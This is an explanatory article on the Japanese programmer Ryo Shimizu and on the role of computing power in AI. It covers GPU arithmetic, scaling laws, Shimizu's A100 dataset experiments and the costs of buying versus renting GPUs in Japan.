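# Ryo Shimizu on computing power, GPUs and scaling as the driver of AI progress

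## Who Ryo Shimizu is, and why AI needs so much computing

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, entrepreneur and writer on artificial intelligence (AI), known online as shi3z. Shimizu founded the software company UEI in 2003 and in 2017 became president of Ghelia, a joint venture that builds AI systems for businesses. Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, and the machines that supply it are expensive. Anyone in Shimizu's position therefore faces the questions of how far AI's progress depends on compute and who can still take part at that price.

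### Programmer and founder

As a student at the University of Electro-Communications, Shimizu helped develop the operating system for a Microsoft games console. According to *Shimizu Ryō*, an April 2017 profile on the news site Nippon.com, Shimizu joined the internet company Dwango in 1998 and became vice-president of its North American arm before moving to UEI (Ubiquitous Entertainment). Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, certified Shimizu as a "genius programmer/super creator", according to TechWave's introduction to a podcast interview. UEI's best-known device was the enchantMOON, a 2013 tablet that users programmed by handwriting. It attracted the attention of Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), and the two companies began a joint research effort, the Delta Project, in 2014. Sony CSL's *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence* describes the project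 as the technical basis of Ghelia. In an interview from about late 2020 on the website of Globis Capital Partners, an investor in Ghelia, Shimizu said that UEI had grown to about 130 people, but that managing more than 20 had proved too difficult (Washio (鷲尾), in *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る*). Shimizu also said that Sony's first-year budget for the joint work was tiny, and that Sony agreed to a request for a hundred times as much for the second year.

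UEI, Sony CSL and the investment firm WiL founded Ghelia in June 2017. In their announcement, the partners wrote that AI had so far reached only some companies with ample funds, and that using it still took engineering skill. Ghelia therefore aimed to serve the "long tail" of users. Its first product, GHELIA Studio, was to let customers upload data, pick a type of AI and start training it without writing code. According to the announcement, the software would still need a server with an Nvidia GPU (a graphics processor) and at least 32 gigabytes of memory, although the partners also planned a cloud version.

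Shimizu writes books for general readers as much as for programmers, including *Yoku wakaru jinkō chinō* (Understanding AI) and an introduction to programming as part of a general education. More recent interviews are aimed at working engineers. The title of one in DeveloperZine, *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質* (2026), begins with a phrase that translates roughly as "Culture is a technique for reducing tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process and that users pay for. In the sequel, *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」*, Shimizu argues that once AI writes the code, engineers remain valuable for being human. Shimizu has also reported an error on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, from a machine with four Nvidia A100 GPUs.

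### Why neural networks run on GPUs

In the interview with Washio, Shimizu said that nothing had astonished people at AI conferences more than a machine winning at Go, since winning means analysing a position and choosing a strategy. The Go program AlphaGo is also a good first example of how much computing AI needs. The IPA, which certified Shimizu, estimated training times for one of AlphaGo's networks, which had only 4 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It calculated that if learning from 30 million board positions takes three weeks on 50 GPUs, it would take 300 weeks on CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers.

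A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and produces another list. To get each output number, it multiplies each input number by a parameter and adds up the products. Doing this for many input lists at once means multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns gives about 16.8 million outputs, each needing 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. No output depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at the same time.

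A CPU has few such units. Goshima (五島) explains in *GPU の 基礎* ("The basics of GPUs", 2023), a lecture at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, that most of a CPU's area goes to scheduling, which means getting each instruction and the numbers it needs to the arithmetic unit in the same cycle. With a matrix product, the programmer knows long in advance which operation will happen where and when, so a GPU can omit most of the scheduling circuits and fill the space with arithmetic units. GPUs can also apply one instruction to many numbers at once, use shorter numbers that take less room, and save power with special matrix units that perform 128 operations for every 48 numbers they fetch or store. Goshima credits each of these techniques with at most around a doubling, and attributes the order-of-magnitude difference between GPUs and CPUs to the missing scheduling.

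Goshima compares Nvidia's H100 GPU, at 4,000 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), with an Intel CPU at less than 1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPU's is for 8-bit numbers and the CPU's is for 64-bit ones. Nvidia also reaches 4,000 only by counting a mode that skips half the entries of a matrix when they are zero. When both chips use 32-bit numbers, the gap shrinks to roughly tenfold. Zenn's *sgemm(single precision matmul)性能のメモ*, a developer's note, gives 15 to 20 TFLOPS for an A100 GPU and 1 to 2 for several CPUs. The rest of the GPU's lead depends on neural networks tolerating low-precision numbers. The A100's matrix units peak at 312 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training.

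### How much compute each stage needs

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or write better Japanese. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

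A simple rule gives the compute for training. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens, and C for the total of arithmetic operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, in what is called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards from the error, with two more matrix products for each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer before can be corrected too. Each takes another 2 operations per parameter, for a total of 6. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which matter for very long texts. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations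 per token.

The table applies the rule to a model with 7 billion parameters. The times assume four A100s achieving 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Stage | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 5.3 years |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 14 minutes |
| Inference, one answer | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 0.03 seconds |

So a small firm can fine-tune a model of this size on one machine, but can't pretrain it there in any useful time. The last figure is too optimistic, though, because it counts only arithmetic. To write one token for one user, a GPU has to read every parameter from memory, which at 16 bits each comes to 14 gigabytes. At the 1.55 terabytes per second that Zenn gives for an A100, that takes about 9 milliseconds, or 9 seconds for the whole answer. Operators get around this by answering many users at once,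 so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. Inference takes 2 operations per parameter for each token and pretraining takes 6, so a model has used as much compute on inference as on pretraining once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

What does a developer get for more compute? In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, its data and its compute grow. Such a fitted curve is called a scaling law. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

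L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters. The third, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

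Because N and D stand under small powers, each further gain costs far more than the one before. Starting from a model of 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, and making both ten times larger at every step, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
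| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Every row takes a hundred times the compute of the one above it and brings about half the gain. This isn't clearly bad news, because loss doesn't measure usefulness and the formula doesn't predict which abilities a fall of 0.06 brings. The constants are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), they got a higher minimum loss (E = 1.82) and a steeper return to data (β = 0.37). With their numbers, going from 70 to 700 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12.

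The two original papers gave different advice on how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go into a bigger model. With a hundred times the compute, they recommended a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, so roughly tenfold each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a broad exam of general knowledge on which it scored 67.5% against 60%. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed in 2024 that much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues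 had worked with smaller models and left some of the parameters out of their count.

Chinchilla showed that smaller models could compete with larger ones. This helped people with little hardware only to a degree, since Chinchilla's training run would take the four A100s of the earlier example about 37 years. Developers have since moved away from its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as well. A small model takes less computing to run, so it can be worth training one far longer than the formula recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

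The formula also counts tokens without measuring their quality. Makoto Saitō, chief operating officer of Shimizu's company Ghelia, told Washio that good algorithms were already public and that the quality of the data determined who won. For a Ghelia system that diagnoses pupils' weak subjects, the client, a tutoring company, had tens of thousands of pupils take a test designed for the purpose. This was a narrower kind of AI than a general language model, and Saitō's remark doesn't refute scaling laws.

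### Compute beyond pretraining

Both papers dealt only with pretraining. Since about 2024 developers have put a growing share of their compute into other stages, including inference. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer uses more tokens, at 2 × N operations each, and often does better. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that this effect can be achieved with little training. They fine-tuned an existing model of 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they made it continue by adding the word "Wait". This raised its score on problems from a hard American mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, after which forcing more reasoning stopped helping.

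Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the compute goes to inference, because the model has to write all those attempts. For some years nobody had a scaling law they could use to plan this stage. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening towards a ceiling. They could predict the final result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part.

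Different training recipes had different ceilings. Some choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling, while others, such as the type of loss function, changed the ceiling. A recipe that looked better on a small budget could end up worse on a large one. More compute only brings a run closer to its recipe's limit, so at this stage the method matters as well as the amount of compute.

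## The GPU machines Shimizu bought and built, and the argument about access

The search for a reinforcement-learning scaling law took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A server with eight GPUs supplies about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, so it would have needed almost six years to do the same work. Shimizu ran his published experiments on a machine of roughly that size.

### Experiments on one server

In late 2023 Shimizu was testing how well other developers' models handled Japanese. He used a Japanese version of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers to open-ended questions out of ten. *shisa 7b v1*, which presents a Japanese-English chat model, includes eight of his scores in its comparison table. They ranged from 8.41 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo down to 1.31 for a 13-billion-parameter model from LLM-jp, a Japanese research group. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Tokyo company ELYZA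 scored 4.86, so size did not reliably predict the score. One large GPU is enough to test open models like these, since 13 billion parameters at 16 bits take up 26 gigabytes.

Shimizu's next project used a machine with seven 80-gigabyte A100s, for a total of 560 gigabytes of GPU memory. Shimizu had a language model turn articles from the Japanese Wikipedia into conversations of several turns, the kind of text that developers use to fine-tune chat models. The model was LLaMA Pro 8B, whose parameters anyone can download. Tencent's researchers released it in January 2024, so the run can't have been earlier. It produced 10,000 conversations in 24 hours, and automatic screening left about 3,000. Shimizu published these on Hugging Face with a warning that no human had checked them. The dataset credits "Tsuginosuke AI SuperComputer" and a company called FreeAI Ltd. for the computing.

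The same machine generated 60,000 conversations in 18 days for a larger version, also on Hugging Face. *ja_conv_wikipedia_llama2pro8b_10k*, released by shi3z, contains about 10,900 rows of the same kind.

Both runs probably left much of the machine's speed unused. Each conversation took about one minute of a GPU's time in the first run and three minutes in the second. If a conversation came to 1,000 tokens, an A100 generating one conversation at a time should have needed about 10 seconds, based on how fast it reads parameters from memory. Generating dozens at once would have been faster still. Free software such as vLLM could already do this, and a later error log from Shimizu's machine shows an environment with that name. Better software may have increased output more than a second server, which would only have doubled it.

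The error log comes from a test of InternLM2.5, an open-weight model that a Shanghai laboratory released in July 2024 and that can take in a million tokens at once. In *1M inference error on A100 80GBx4 System*, Shimizu, posting as shi3z, wrote of having "immediately tried to run it on my 8x A100 80GB system". The program stopped with four out-of-memory errors. The post has four GPUs in its title and eight in its text, so Shimizu's posts contain three different counts in all.

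Eight such GPUs hold 640 gigabytes, which should have been enough. A language model generates each new token using stored results for all the earlier ones, known as the KV cache. In this model the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or 131 gigabytes for a million tokens, and the parameters take up another 15 gigabytes. Even four GPUs have room for that. The settings are a more likely cause, because the program Shimizu used reserves a share of each GPU's memory in advance and can reserve too much. The model's developers replied asking for the configuration, and the exchange ended there.

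Shimizu doesn't give Tsuginosuke's price or maker in his posts. Nvidia's own server with eight A100s, the DGX A100, gives an idea of what housing such a machine takes. According to Nvidia, it weighs 123 kilograms and draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, more than four times what an ordinary Japanese wall socket supplies.

### What Shimizu has said about access

The idea that access to compute decides who can do AI consists of three separate claims: nobody can learn by experiment without a GPU, people who own a machine try things that people paying by the hour don't, and organisations with more compute win.

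Shimizu's posts about these runs don't argue for any of the three. When discussing who gets to use AI, Shimizu has raised other obstacles. The announcement of Ghelia's founding in June 2017 named money and engineering skill. In the interview with Washio from about late 2020, Shimizu wanted to put the profits from business clients into consumer products, either a free service like Google or an expensive tool like Photoshop. Shimizu said Ghelia had worked on the second kind for some time, but it was still too hard to use for people without knowledge of AI to benefit. Ryōhei Minami, who handled Globis's investment in Ghelia, thought the shortage was of people who could apply AI in a business.

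This doesn't mean that Shimizu rejects the three claims. Keeping a large machine at hand and using it for work that is mostly thrown away fits the first two rather well. But Shimizu's actions aren't an argument for the claims, so the claims need testing on other grounds.

### What eight A100s can train

Nvidia (2020) advertises the DGX A100 at 5 petaFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure assumes a mode that skips zeros. Without that mode, the machine's eight A100s reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of this, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dividing the number of operations a task needs by this rate gives its running time in seconds.

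| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
| Pretrain a 561-million-parameter model on 11.2 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours |
| Train an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 days |
| Pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 68 days |
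| Pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 23 years |
| A run at the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 10²⁶ | 3,200 years |

Skill and patience with one server would not be enough for the last of these. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 100,000 A100s, or nearly 13,000 such servers, which would have to sustain the same 40% while exchanging data across a network.

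Memory also limits the size of the model that can be trained. During ordinary training, a GPU has to hold the parameters, their gradients (how the error depends on each parameter) and the running averages that the training method keeps, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. With 640 gigabytes, that allows at most 40 billion parameters, before counting any working space. Running a finished model takes far less memory. Each parameter needs 2 bytes at 16 bits, or half a byte if the owner rounds it to 4 bits. At 4 bits, even a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and fits.

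The 10-hour row is the relevant one for learning by experiment. It corresponds to nanochat, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025 for training a small chat model from start to finish. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that Karpathy suggested renting a server with eight H100s at about $24 an hour. Four hours, or about $100, produces a model that can just about hold a conversation, and 12 hours produces one slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The model is small enough that Willison expected it to run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer.

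The same pretraining would take seven to fourteen months on a CPU, even if it never fell below the 1 to 2 TFLOPS that Zenn gives for several CPUs. Someone who has to wait that long for one result can't learn much by trial and error. A CPU is enough for toy networks, but anyone who wants to learn how language models behave in training needs a GPU. They don't need to own one, and many students can afford $100.

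### Owning and renting

Owning the machine may lead people to try more. At Karpathy's price of about $3 per GPU-hour, Shimizu's 24-hour run would have cost around $500 to rent and the 18-day run around $9,000. (An H100 is faster than an A100, so the real bills would have been lower.) For someone who already owns a machine, the extra cost of a run is mostly electricity. That person might well start an 18-day job but never approve a $9,000 invoice for it, particularly after a first attempt in which 70% of the output was unusable. People are probably also more likely to try a new million-token model as soon as it appears if they already have the hardware.

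Ghelia's Saitō described a similar effect to Washio. At Sony, a hardware company, a prototype alone cost 1 to 2 billion yen, so managers were slow to approve one, whereas software companies tended to build something first and correct it later. Saitō was talking about company culture, not GPUs, but in both cases people experiment more when each attempt is cheap.

Still, this is a claim about habits, and we can't tell from one person's runs what that person would have done with a rented machine. Renting makes some experiments easier. Someone with a budget for 68 days on eight GPUs can instead rent 80 for about a week and get the result in time to try again. An owner of A100s is also stuck with them when something better comes out. So owning probably encourages long, low-priority jobs with uncertain results, while renting suits people who know what they want to run and want the answer quickly.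 How the full cost of buying compares with that of renting depends on how many hours a year the machine is in use.

### The objection from open-weight models

Much of the useful work in AI no longer requires a large machine, because someone else has already done the pretraining. Shimizu's experiments with LLaMA Pro are an example. The model extends Llama 2, which Meta pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining even the smallest version of Llama 2 would have taken eight A100s 2.7 years, but Shimizu could benefit from that work by downloading a model.

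It also means that the 68-day run in the table would usually be a waste of time, because the resulting model would be trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which anyone can download in minutes. Pretraining on one server makes sense only as a way to learn, or for a language or subject that the released models barely cover.

Adapting a released model is a much better use for such a server. *Details of the fine-tuned v1.1 model* (2024) reports running times from LLM-jp, the group whose earlier model had come last in the borrowed scores. The group used eight A100s with 40 gigabytes each, half the memory of Shimizu's. Training all 13 billion parameters took about 61 hours. At 16 bytes per parameter, this needs some 208 of the GPUs' 320 gigabytes, so the group split everything across the GPUs and moved some of it to the server's ordinary memory,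 which frees GPU memory but slows training. The other method, LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices, took about 14 hours.

LLM-jp stopped the full training after about two and a half passes through the examples because the model was memorising them and its error on text held back for checking had begun to rise. A bigger machine would only have reached that point sooner, so at that stage the group needed more or better examples.

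Organisations with more compute may still win, because a free model can be very good and still lose to a better one. This was already happening in professional Go by 2019. A column in IPSJ Magazine (2019), the journal of Japan's information-processing society, describes how Japanese and Korean players studied with free programs such as Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the volunteer-built Leela Zero. On a good PC these were stronger than any human. But Tencent's program Fine Art beat them more than 90% of the time, and only top Chinese players could use it to look for answers to the moves their opponents had learned from the free programs. China and Korea had been level at the top before AI, but by 2019 China was pulling away. According to the column, companies developed most Go programs because the work required enormous computing resources. Google had used 5,000 of its own AI chips for AlphaZero.

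Better training methods weakened that advantage in computing. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by David Wu, describes KataGo, a free program that overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Eight GPUs of the same kind could do this in about 71 days. Facebook had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks to train ELF OpenGo. But organisations with large machines can use better methods too, and run them on more hardware.

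So the value of a small machine depends on what its owner wants. If a firm needs a program to sort its documents, a free model that can do the job stays just as useful even if a rival has a better one. But a Go player preparing for a match, or a company trying to sell the best model in the world, has to beat competitors, so more compute is an advantage.

People who build on open-weight models also depend on the companies that release them. Shimizu noted that Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use of the conversations. But the licence forbids using the model's output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family, a serious restriction because the obvious use for the conversations is fine-tuning. If Meta or Tencent kept its next model closed, the owner of one server could keep adapting the old model but couldn't train a replacement.

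## Shimizu's reading of scaling laws, their forecasts and their advice to Japanese firms

Shimizu wrote about Japan falling behind in AI years before Japanese developers began building on Llama. Nippon.com's profile, *Shimizu Ryō*, lists one article, dated 12 April 2017, which appears to be *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, first published in Japanese on 30 March that year.

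According to the essay, machine learning made little headway until more powerful computers made deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) possible from the early 2000s. The obstacle in 2017 was a shortage of experts everywhere, because few researchers had worked on machine learning in the 1990s. Hardly any Japanese university had a dedicated deep-learning researcher. Japan's economy ministry had asked Shimizu to help plan two sessions on deep learning for a 2016 AI conference, and one academic joked that nobody would attend a session with "deep learning" in its title.

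Japanese researchers had mostly tried to work out the structure of language and build it into their systems, whereas Google's new translation system of November 2016 learned from examples. The essay comes close to a prediction when Shimizu writes that researchers had to accept that this might be the way forward or risk continuing down a dead-end road. He was right to warn them, since neural networks soon replaced the older methods of translation. But he didn't argue that ever larger networks would keep improving, and Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law was still three years away.

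### What scaling laws predict

No known text by Shimizu discusses scaling laws, DeepSeek's efficient models or 1-bit models. It is therefore unclear whether Shimizu sees the laws only as an empirical regularity or believes that scaling will lead to general intelligence.

The scaling laws support only the first reading, because they predict loss, not abilities. Wolfe notes in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that Kaplan and colleagues' trends span eight orders of magnitude in compute. That is a very long range for a fitted curve, but the curve doesn't show at what loss a model will be able to run a company.

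Theorists have also begun to explain the curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives a loss that falls with the cube root of the number of parameters and of the amount of training text. If a developer increases both at the same rate, each grows as the square root of compute, so the loss falls as compute to the power of −1/6. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants imply a similar exponent, about −0.15. At −1/6, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, and 64 times the compute removes half.

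Efficient models need less compute for a given result, but they still fit this pattern. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the 6 × N × D rule, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1, which V3 matched or beat on most tests. A formula fitted to older designs couldn't have predicted the saving. But a developer with the better design can still get better results by using more compute.

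1-bit models mainly reduce memory use. In the best-known version each parameter is −1, 0 or 1, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 1.4 gigabytes instead of 14. This helps people who run models on small machines, but it helps much less with training, because developers keep a more precise copy of the parameters while adjusting them.

### Forecasts

No dated forecast by Shimizu about AI has been found. The only date in the interview with Washio, from about late 2020, was for a consumer product that Ghelia had planned to launch early the next year but had to postpone, partly because of the pandemic.

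Shimizu did claim in that interview, without saying when it would happen, that AI could make management decisions from a company's profit-and-loss account and balance sheet, and could learn from large amounts of data to make them more accurately than people. He started from AI's success at Go and didn't mention compute.

Go is a poor guide to management, though. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, with a known winner each time, so more compute gives it more experience. A company has perhaps four sets of results a year, and nobody learns how the options it rejected would have turned out. Extra compute can't supply those missing results. Pretraining on general text, which Shimizu didn't mention in 2020, has since made language models useful for reading accounts. Whether they also make better decisions than managers would have to be tested separately, by comparing real decisions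 and their results.

### What to spend on and whom to hire

Shimizu's clearest advice to firms is to spend on AI only where it will earn money. Shimizu told Washio that Ghelia took only projects likely to keep producing value for the client, and criticised competitors that stop at a proof of concept, a trial showing that an idea can work. With the tutoring company, the reasoning was that better results for pupils might attract new customers and justify higher fees. Ghelia sells the long-term support that this advice favours, so Shimizu isn't a neutral adviser. But the advice is also a good rule for buying computing power, because a firm that doesn't yet know whether a project will make money can't know how many GPU hours it will need.

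Shimizu's emphasis on hiring has changed. The 2017 essay was about the shortage of deep-learning experts. By 2026, according to a DeveloperZine interview with Shimizu, AI could write a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes. In the second part of the interview, Shimizu says an engineer's value is moving to psychology, broad learning and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is watching.

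Shimizu's remark that culture is a technique for reducing tokens probably belongs to the same line of thought. Someone who knows the right concept can ask for it in a sentence and may avoid paying for the tokens used in many failed attempts. If knowing the concept cuts ten attempts to two, it saves 80% of the compute.

A spreadsheet is an easy case because everyone already knows what a spreadsheet should do. With a new product, someone has to work that out, which supports Shimizu's advice. The advice is less suited to a firm that runs its own GPUs. Shimizu's million-token test stopped with memory errors on a machine that should have had enough memory, and fixing that kind of problem takes an engineer who knows the software.

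### Training a model or adapting one

Rental prices show how much a firm saves by adapting an existing model. *ジョブ課金で使えるAI研究・学習向けGPUクラスタ* (2026), an advertisement from the Japanese cloud company Highreso, offers Nvidia's B200 GPU at ¥22 a minute including tax, or ¥1,320 an hour, with a minimum rental of one GPU for one minute. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one B200 does nearly as much arithmetic as the eight A100s in the earlier examples.

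| Task | B200 hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 0.13 | ¥170 |
| Train an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens | 130 | ¥170,000 |
| Pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | 1,800 | ¥2.4 million |
| Pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 222,000 | ¥290 million |
| Pretrain a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens | 11.7 million | ¥15 billion |

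The actual costs would be higher, because these figures leave out failed runs, data preparation and staff. The last row corresponds to the largest Llama 3.1, which Meta lets others download. Leonard Lin and Adam Lensenmayer adapted it into Shisa V2 405B, a Japanese model that Willison covered in June 2025. In the developers' own tests, Shisa beat GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and it matched GPT-4o on the Japanese MT-Bench.

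Even adapting a model of this size can require a large cluster. Training all 405 billion parameters, at 16 bytes each, takes about 6.5 terabytes of GPU memory, or at least 36 B200s. A firm that needs such a cluster for a few weeks has little reason to own one.

Adaptation also has limits. In *言語モデルの再利用のスケーリングに対する悪影響*, a study from the Japanese AI company SB Intuitions, Liew and Kato measured how much a model gains from a second stage of training. They found that the exponent in the second stage's scaling law shrank in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens used in the first stage. If the exponent fell from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, ten times as much second-stage text would remove about 11% of the avoidable loss instead of 21%.

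A firm should still hardly ever start from scratch, because the well-trained model starts from a much lower loss, and 10 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on. But a firm that plans to teach a model Japanese law by training it on a huge amount of legal text may gain less than it hopes, so it should try a small run first.

Japanese developers have also been moving away from size. LLM-jp stopped updating a chart of models' parameter counts after 2024, explaining that developers now compete through training methods and data. In *シンプルなTest-time Scalingの紹介*, written for the Matsuo Institute, 渡部 (2025) gives cost as a reason for the interest in longer reasoning at inference, because only some research institutions can afford large-scale pretraining. But a firm that uses longer reasoning pays for the extra tokens in every answer.

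### Buying or renting

Shimizu's own machines are no guide to what a firm should do, and no advice from Shimizu on buying or renting has come to light. A firm can instead calculate how long a machine must work to pay for itself:

hours of use to break even = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so electricity and cooling might cost ¥60 an hour per GPU. Assuming another ¥60 for space, repairs and staff, the running cost is ¥120, and an owner saves ¥1,200 for every hour of use compared with renting at Highreso's price. Sellers usually quote prices for such servers only on request, so the table uses three assumed prices per GPU, each including a share of the server.

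| Assumed price per GPU | Hours to break even | At full use | At half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥6 million | 5,000 | 7 months | 14 months |
| ¥10 million | 8,300 | 11 months | 23 months |
| ¥15 million | 12,500 | 17 months | 34 months |

Few firms come close to the full use that makes buying look good. Fujitsu's *AI Computing Broker Walking Deck* (2025) cites a 2024 industry report in which companies' average GPU use stayed below 70% even at peak times. Fujitsu sells software to raise that figure, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but even 50% use may be optimistic. A tool that staff use for ten hours a day on 240 working days a year runs 2,400 hours, or 27% of the time. At the middle price, its owner would take about three and a half years to break even. A firm that runs a 130-hour training job every month would take more than five years.

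Rents are also likely to fall as newer GPUs arrive. If the rent for a B200 drops by 30% a year, recovering the middle price takes 14 months instead of 11 at full use, and nearly four years instead of 23 months at half use. An owner could recover some of the money by selling the machine, although its resale price would be falling too.

Renting a GPU by the month, like buying one, means paying for idle time, though on a smaller scale. Edgevana's *A100 PCIE Japan* offers a 40-gigabyte A100 for $0.66 an hour or $483 a month. The monthly price is the hourly rate multiplied by the hours in a month, so a monthly customer who uses the GPU half the time pays $1.32 per hour of use.

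A firm that wants to run a small model around the clock can buy cheaper hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, has sold in Japan for about ¥450,000, the price of renting a B200 for two weeks. It can hold a 13-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. It is much slower than a B200, but that may not matter for a tool with few users.

### Japan's supply of GPUs

Japanese firms have more domestic machines to rent than when Ghelia began. In April 2024 the economy ministry approved up to about ¥72.5 billion in subsidies for AI computing at five companies, including Highreso and Sakura Internet. According to Masayuki Kobayashi's slides for Internet Week 2025, Sakura rents out its own cluster and whole physical servers, for both training and inference. If subsidies cover part of a cloud company's costs, it can charge less than a firm's own unsubsidised machine would cost,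 which favours renting while the subsidies last.

Companies can also pay to use ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs and a peak of 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% of that speed, the whole machine could repeat the pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in a little over three days. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take nearly six months, during which nobody else could use the machine. So Japan's public computing is enough for serious research and mid-sized models, but not for keeping up with the leading laboratories.

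The state also supports model development directly through a programme called GENIAC. GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2026) follows ABEJA, a company that has taken part since the first phase. In the earlier phases, ABEJA released Japanese models built on France's Mixtral and China's Qwen. In the third, it is working on AI agents that can handle critical business operations. Even with state support, ABEJA chose to adapt foreign models and focus on applications, much as Shimizu's profit rule would suggest.

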